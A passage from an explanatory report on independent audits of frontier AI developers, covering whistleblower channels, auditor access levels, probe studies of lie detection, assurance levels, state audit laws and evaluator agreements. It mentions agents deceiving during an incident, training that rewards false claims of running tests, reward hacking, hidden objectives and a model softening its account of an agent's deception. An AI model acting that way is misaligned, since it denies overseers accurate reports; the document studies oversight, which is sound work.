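The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the internal bodies that could have commissioned such a review. But the public reply came from the research leaders, who belong to the management whose decision was in dispute.

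### After the dismissals

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute. OpenAI's current staff have said almost nothing in public, which could reflect fear or the normal caution of employees during a legal dispute.

OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations to let outside assessors in, keep models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He suggests an early test will be whether OpenAI publishes clear rules for working with outside safety groups, as the letter asked. OpenAI has at least not cut off METR. Later in October it announced that researchers from METR and Redwood had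 assessed its safety systems from inside the company in a pilot, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists. Their letter can't compel an answer because they are in the minority party.

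On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Whether staff could safely object is relevant to that claim, so the state may try to obtain records about OpenAI's dismissal of three people. The state's claims are still allegations, and a finding that OpenAI had a poor safety culture would not prove why it fired them.

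### Signs that a channel is failing

The clearest warning that a reporting channel isn't working is a serious fault that staff knew about but nobody reported through it. An OpenAI director could ask whether any of the staff who saw the agents' message boards before the Hugging Face attack considered using the hotline, and if not, why not. They may have thought telling the on-call team was enough, in which case staff would need better instructions more than stronger protection for reporting.

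Case files may also show problems with the channel. People may file only after resigning, or may stop answering the handler's questions. The handler may close most cases as unconfirmed without interviewing anyone. A board should also compare the careers of people who filed with those of similar colleagues two years after the report, because people seldom file a formal retaliation complaint over a lost promotion or a transfer to dull work.

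The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread because it depends on both how many faults there are and what share of them staff report. Suppose staff at one developer know of 20 serious faults in a year and report one in ten, while staff at another know of four and report half. Both boards receive two reports. The first board may even feel safer if it received five in an earlier year.

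Evidence from other industries suggests that heavy use of a reporting channel is often a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports at American public companies, using records from a firm that runs hotlines. Companies whose staff used the system more faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements over the next three years. The study does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may have both more trusting employees and fewer legal problems. But it is a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, or to reward managers with a bonus for keeping the number down.

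When a channel receives few reports, the board needs to know whether there are few faults or staff are afraid to report them. To find out, it needs a set of faults discovered in other ways, such as through monitoring, an outside audit or a customer. Someone independent asks which employees already knew about each fault and whether any of them had reported it. If staff knew about ten of these faults and the channel had received a report of only one, then a total of two reports probably represents about twenty faults that staff knew about. This estimate is rough because it relies on so few cases, and frightened employees may deny that they knew, which would make the channel look better than it is.

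## Deciding what an external auditor may see

An external audit can find faults that staff never reported, but only if the auditor sees the records in which those faults would appear. Auditors generally want more access than developers want to give. To decide what the auditor should see, it helps to take one claim the developer makes and ask what would be different inside the company if the claim were false. The auditor needs only the evidence that would show that difference.

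### Three claims and the evidence for them

To test the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests, an auditor mainly needs to send it requests and see whether any gets a dangerous answer. This requires access to the version customers use, with its safeguards on, and permission to send a great many requests. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors also need a version with the safeguards off, to judge how bad the result could be if the safeguards fail.

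Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 dangerous requests at random from a large collection and the model refuses them all. By a common rule of thumb, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.1 percent. If people send a million such requests in a year, up to 1,000 could still succeed. The rule also assumes that people send the same kinds of request as the auditor did, but attackers look for kinds that nobody tested. The refusals are therefore evidence only about the methods the auditor tried, although a single dangerous answer would be enough to disprove a claim that the model always refuses.

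To check a claim that training did not reward deception, an auditor needs to see the programs that scored the model's work during training and the transcripts of the attempts they scored. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring each attempt with a program and reinforcing whatever scored well. A carelessly written scoring program might reward an agent for saying it had run a test that it had skipped. Questioning the finished model won't settle the claim, because the claim is about what happened during training.

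A small sample of transcripts is not enough to find rare problems. If the program rewarded deception in one out of 10,000 attempts, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing an example. The auditor would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance, far too many to read. Using software to search all the attempts and reading what it finds would be better. The auditor also needs a record of every training run the company carried out, because searching the disclosed runs can't reveal problems in a run the company left out.

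The claim that management followed its own safety policy has little to do with the model. Suppose the policy requires staff to send every serious alert to a director within a day. The directors' file would show only alerts that were handled promptly, because an alert that a manager held back would never reach it. The auditor has to start from the monitor's own list of alerts and check whether a sample of them reached a director in time. At OpenAI, that method could have led an auditor to the alert of 27 June, after which the on-call team advised letting the ExploitGym run continue.

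| Evidence | The model refuses dangerous requests | Training did not reward deception | Management followed its own safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The version customers use, and one without safeguards | Saved copies from before and after each main stage of training | None, unless the auditor wants to repeat a test the policy requires |
| Weights | Useful for stronger attacks, and essential if the developer plans to release them | Useful for studying what the model learned | None |
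| Training data | Enough to check that it did not contain the auditor's test requests | Tasks, scoring programs and scored attempts from every run | None |
| Logs | Samples of real requests that the safeguards blocked or let through, and a record of changes to the model in use | A list of all training runs, with the computing power each one used | Alerts and releases, taken from the systems that first recorded them |
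| Documents | The developer's definition of a dangerous request, and a description of the safeguards | Design notes for the scoring programs, and known cases of reward hacking | Every dated version of the policy, release checklists, exceptions and board minutes |
| Interviews | Engineers who maintain the safeguards | Researchers who wrote or changed the scoring programs | Staff at several levels, including any who objected, without their managers present |

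METR's agreement with OpenAI shows how much the choice of claim matters. The transcripts let the investigators describe in detail what the agents did. But because the agreement did not cover training or the company's own conduct, the investigators could not have judged the second or third claim even with ten times as many transcripts.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Most of the debate about access concerns the model itself. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer does, usually through an API (the interface that lets other programs use the model). With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and can usually fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. Grey-box access is anything in between.

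Definitions of black-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model uses to choose each word, in an audit they otherwise describe as black-box, while Goyal and colleagues treat logits as a step beyond black-box access. An access agreement should therefore list exactly what the auditor gets.

Early outside evaluations of large models relied mostly on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, study how the model works inside and fine-tune it. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results, which is most of what the second and third claims above require.

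Later experiments give them some support. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But they also cite a comparison in which white-box detectors of deception did only slightly better than black-box ones.

### Can data or computing power replace access?

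Goyal and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether an auditor can make up for limited access by asking more questions or using a more powerful method of analysis. If so, a developer could offer those instead of access to its model's internals.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do one audit task. They then varied three resources:

- **Access** ran from the model's output alone, through its raw scores, to its hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer closest to the output.
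- **Data** meant the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use.
- **Compute** meant the size of the probe, counted in adjustable parameters.

For each combination, they trained a new probe and measured how well it did on unseen cases. They ran every combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point. If two combinations gave the same result, an auditor could in principle replace one with the other.

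In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that sort cases into two classes. The probes used between 4 and 100 queries and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. Enlarging the probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

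In the manipulation task, a hypothetical developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer while looking equally confident. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and scored each probe by how often it would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

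With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer may help because it carries information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model and larger probes rarely helped, so neither could replace access. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.7, which means many probes would still have missed a good deal of cheating.

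The lie-detection task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and a public collection of their honest and dishonest replies. Some of the models' instructions told them to deceive the user. The probe had to identify the dishonest replies, and the researchers scored it the same way as in the manipulation task.

Adding one hidden layer raised probe scores here by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Using more transcripts without a hidden layer achieved only part of that gain. Probes with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored by probes with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. Probes with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

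The results behind these averages varied by model. Using only the reply text, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a Mistral model. More transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers only on the Mistral model. A rule that sets the right level of access for one model could therefore be wrong for another.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model picks a different answer because its user seems dangerous, probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made these results slightly worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie. The researchers suspect that the extra information made the probes fit too closely to the lies they were trained on, perhaps by picking up signs that the model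 had been told to lie.

It would be a mistake to use this study's exchange rates in a negotiation with a frontier developer. Two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, trained on artificial data. In all three, the auditor was a probe trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. A human audit team bases each question on the last answer, reads documents and interviews staff, and it rarely has a set of confirmed lies from the model it is investigating.

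The study's measure of compute is also narrow. It counts the size of the probe but not the compute needed to run the model under audit, so it can't be used to judge whether the $400,000 worth of computing credits that METR used was enough. Because other methods might do better with the same resources, the results set a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. The advice to negotiate access, data and compute together for each claim still applies. For the claim about refusals, an auditor might reasonably give up some white-box access in return for many more queries.

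### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know what the auditor checked and what it accepted from the company without checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
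|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
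| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion among several parties, or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

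In an AAL-1 audit, auditors examine one system, mostly through an API, with limited non-public information. Readers can mistake a finding about that one model for a finding about the company. AAL-2 adds grey-box access, unredacted safety documents, records of past incidents and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditors also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors agreed on common methods.

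METR's investigation at OpenAI fell between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its access to unredacted transcripts and its conversations with researchers went beyond what AAL-1 requires, but it was far shorter than an AAL-2 audit and did not cover the company's decision records.

The top two levels depend on tools that don't yet work well enough. An AAL-3 auditor has to know about every major training run, which requires compute accounting, meaning a reliable record of what the company's chips were used for. The company would also need to provide cryptographic evidence of how it trained a model, so that nobody could later substitute a more favorable account. AAL-4 assumes that the company has ample resources and is trying hard to cheat. It requires chips that produce verifiable records of what they ran, logs that reveal any tampering, surprise inspections, and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers.

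In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. AAL-3 is also difficult for organisational reasons, since the auditor may examine any decision in the company and needs continuous access to internal messages about safety, which few companies would grant to anyone.

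The missing tools affect the three claims unequally. An AAL-1 audit can test refusals against known attacks, and an AAL-2 audit can check management's conduct in a sample of decisions. But the claim that training did not reward deception covers everything the company trained. An AAL-2 auditor sees samples of the logs and part of the data, and can't detect a training run the company left out. For now, such an auditor can honestly report only on the runs the company disclosed.

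Audit findings can go out of date. If a developer retrains a model the week after an audit, the new version may no longer refuse requests that the old one refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the model version and safety settings it applies to, and expire when either changes. A finding about how the board works might stay valid for six months or a year.

### What developers fear losing

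Developers have real secrets to protect. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot from the company's training methods. Even API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues list studies in which outsiders used it to recover training data or train another model on the first model's answers. Privacy law may restrict who can read users' conversations, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. An auditor who works for two competitors might also carry ideas from one to the other, even without meaning to.

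Other industries have found ways to show secrets to outsiders. Auditors can read sensitive files on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could exploit it. An audit firm can also split the work, so that the person who studies the training data never sees the security plans. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks.

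An auditor can test a developer's model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, so that each party sees only the agreed results. This keeps the model confidential and also hides the test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. OpenMined, which builds software for this purpose, has tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves suit the claim about refusals and would help with searches of training data, but they are little use for finding out why a manager overruled a warning.

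Security measures can also weaken an audit. An auditor who may not take notes or copies will find it hard to compare documents read on different days, or to defend a finding that the company disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. If the developer supplies that system, the summary could also filter what the auditor learns. METR found, for example, that an OpenAI model softened its account of an agent's deception. Letting one auditor with suitable clearance read the original would be safer.

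When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues advise the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as the rules of financial auditing allow. This means counting the missing evidence against the developer's claim. It is fairer than assuming the worst whenever a developer doesn't disclose something, because the auditor has asked for a particular record and the developer has had a chance to explain. If they disagree about whether the explanation is good enough, a mediator should decide quickly so that the developer can't delay the audit until after the release.

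### Who can require an audit

A duty to be audited requires a developer to arrange for somebody to examine it, while a right to audit lets an outside body begin an examination and demand evidence even if the developer objects. This difference matters most after an incident, when a company may not want to invite anyone in.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

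The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mainly requires the auditor to check something close to the third claim above. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially done so. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor checks the claims about refusals and training only if the developer's framework includes commitments about them, so a vague framework leaves less to check. The audit doesn't cover the law's separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, so an auditor might never ask whether the company had punished someone for reporting a danger.

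The law gives the auditor broad but loosely defined access. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified how the bill would protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

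The law doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. If a developer withholds board minutes, the auditor can record this in the report or resign, but only the state attorney general can sue. The fine for failing to have the required audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is about the price of a single AAL-2 audit, so developers that comply will probably do so more to protect their reputation than to avoid the fine.

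California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating an AI system in the state. The law gives developers one modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that the system passed through a recognised audit, though this doesn't settle the case.

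A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits in California without registering, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register should make incompetent or compromised auditors easier to exclude, but registering doesn't give an auditor the right to enter a developer's offices. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards requirements still to come. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York doesn't require independent audits either.

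The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, would add federal audit requirements for frontier AI companies, according to Goyal and colleagues. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard required audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315.

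On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that backed out would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

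None of the laws Illinois and California have passed gives an auditor the right to start an audit uninvited. An annual audit under SB 315 might have examined the ignored alerts many months after the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI's framework had covered them. Australia's planned regulator would come closer to providing this right, since it could penalise a company that refused an independent check.

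## Keeping the auditor independent: selection, payment and publication

An auditor who sees every record may still write a lenient report if the company being audited decides whether to rehire them. Economists have measured this effect, and how much new rules can reduce it, at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price,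 many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The audits were cheap, and their reports were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine airborne dust and soot), but 59 percent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors therefore cleared 93 of every 100 plants, and at least 52 of those 93 were over the limit, so more than half of the clean reports were false.

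The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

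Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same season and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserves those for readings far above the limit. The researchers took these final measurements about six months after the last audit visits.

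### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment changed all the rules at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and repeat visits achieve little if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient.

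Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Neither rule prevented the false readings. Relying on auditor rotation for AI is risky for the same reason, since a new auditor chosen by the developer has as much reason to be lenient as the old one.

Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. No instrument measures whether a model would sabotage its developer, and two honest teams can interpret the same transcripts differently. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, while only a handful of organisations now examine frontier developers from the inside. Its plants risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, though about three in ten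 still didn't, whereas AI developers mostly let auditors in by choice. The researchers also raised the money in the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry would keep paying into one.

The researchers caution that the results may not hold in other sectors. But it is hard to see how anything specific to pollution would explain the behaviour of the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules. They had the same staff and equipment at both kinds of plant, yet what they reported depended on who had chosen them, who paid them and whether anyone would check their reports.

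### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". OpenAI's Sam Altman had also pledged to match the employee-level access, according to thezvi.

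That month, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, while METR was finishing a separate review of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

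The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from METR's reports, from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi quotes. A dash means that neither Reuters' coverage nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the term.

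| | Faculty at Anthropic (September) | METR's review of research speed at Anthropic (August to October) | METR embedded at Anthropic (from October) | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Not settled at the announcement | Internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, plus about 15 interviews | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, agreed separately for each assessor |
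| Duration | – | 11 weeks | – | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | – | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | No fee | No fee for METR; – for the others |
| Approval of what staff say | Not settled at the announcement | Covered by the redaction right | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof |
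| Redaction | Not settled at the announcement | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories; METR may publicly question a redaction | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports from Apollo; no public results from Transluce on internal-only models; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

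METR's October agreement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training on scored attempts). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn see its agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

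OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer engagements to follow, and says they support its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements can easily support those commitments because the accord doesn't specify how independent reviews should work.

### Who chooses the auditor

The developer chose the evaluator in all of these arrangements. Anthropic has published sensible criteria for evaluators, including that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but it also decides who meets those criteria.

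Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. One evaluator in that tier, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. An evaluator hoping for such a promotion has much the same reason to please the company as a Gujarat auditor who hoped for another contract.

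METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One of its objections was to how the company had interpreted a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. However, METR is well known and would be hard to replace, so a small firm with one large client could reasonably expect worse treatment.

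Random assignment would stop developers choosing their own evaluators, but only if there are enough qualified teams. With eight teams, four developers and a rule against working for two developers at once, the last developer to draw would still have five possible evaluators, or fewer if some had conflicts of interest. In a specialised field such as biosecurity, there may be only two teams. In a practical version, a public body would keep the list, draw lots for general audits and appoint specialists directly. The developer could reject a team only for a stated reason, such as its work for a rival.

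The prospect of being bought or hired by the developer can also weaken an evaluator's independence. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is far more than any audit fee. A cooling-off rule would forbid a developer to buy its evaluator, or to hire the people who led an assessment, for perhaps a year after the report. But few people can do this work, and some would avoid it if it kept them out of the best-paid jobs in their field, so the rule should probably cover only senior assessors and compensate them for the wait.

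Reuters reported that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. This could make evaluators less independent, because an organisation limited to one developer would lose all its current embedded work if that developer ended the agreement. Applying the restriction to individual assessors rather than their whole organisation would protect the secrets about as well.

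### Who pays

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays a firm affects its work, even when the firm is well established. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

METR avoids this pressure by relying on donations. It accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. With that much money, METR could lose any one developer's goodwill without financial trouble. But it still needs access to do its work, so access has partly replaced the fee as the thing a developer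 can withhold.

Donations have limits as a general solution. Donors can change their minds, and a developer could argue that people who give money because they fear AI prefer to fund alarming reports. Few donors would pay for a routine yearly audit of every developer.

A central pool would suit routine audits better. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. If five developers each had one a year, and other teams repeated a fifth of the work at the same price, the pool would need about $6 million, or $1.2 million per developer. That is 0.24 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in Illinois's audit law. The body running the pool would set the fee in advance and pay it regardless of what the auditor found. The fee would also have to be high enough to cover the work, since low-priced audits in Gujarat were often ones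 that nobody had carried out.

Paying the auditor up front is a weaker remedy, but it needs no new institution. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required them to charge for ratings up front. A client who has already paid can't withhold the fee because of a bad result, but can still choose a different agency next time.

Until such rules exist, evaluators' reports should at least include their fees, any free computing they received and any other business they have with the developer. Coverage by Reuters and ITPro doesn't include fees for Faculty, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, so readers can't judge from it how much each would lose by offending the developer.

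### Who decides what the public may read

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more control over publication than their pledges implied. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

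Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

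The replies from Anthropic and OpenAI leave much of the account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wants to approve newcomers' reports, which is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve reports but described a right to redact them, whose scope depends on what OpenAI treats as confidential.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, the evaluator METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

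Apollo accepted a stricter rule on interviews. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it finds. If it can't get those records and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

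The rule sensibly recognizes that an employee can be wrong and that publishing the error would be unfair to OpenAI. But it also lets OpenAI hold back testimony that no document supports, and after the autumn's dismissals an engineer might not want OpenAI to know that such a conversation took place. A better rule would let Apollo publish the claim as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's answer and without details that could identify the speaker.

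### When the evidence goes and the conclusion stays

A company's right to redact can keep important evidence from readers even when the evaluator is free to publish its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement. The terms were much like those of the Hugging Face investigation, in that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR states that it freely shared its "highest-level conclusions about risk", but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

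METR mainly concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The published report includes some of the evidence for this. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes the report as saying that scores on Anthropic's version of a public index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers can dispute these numbers because they can see how much the result depends on the method.

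Another important finding is that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from continuing, but readers can't check it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers who doubt the finding can judge it only by METR's reputation.

METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. METR also admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

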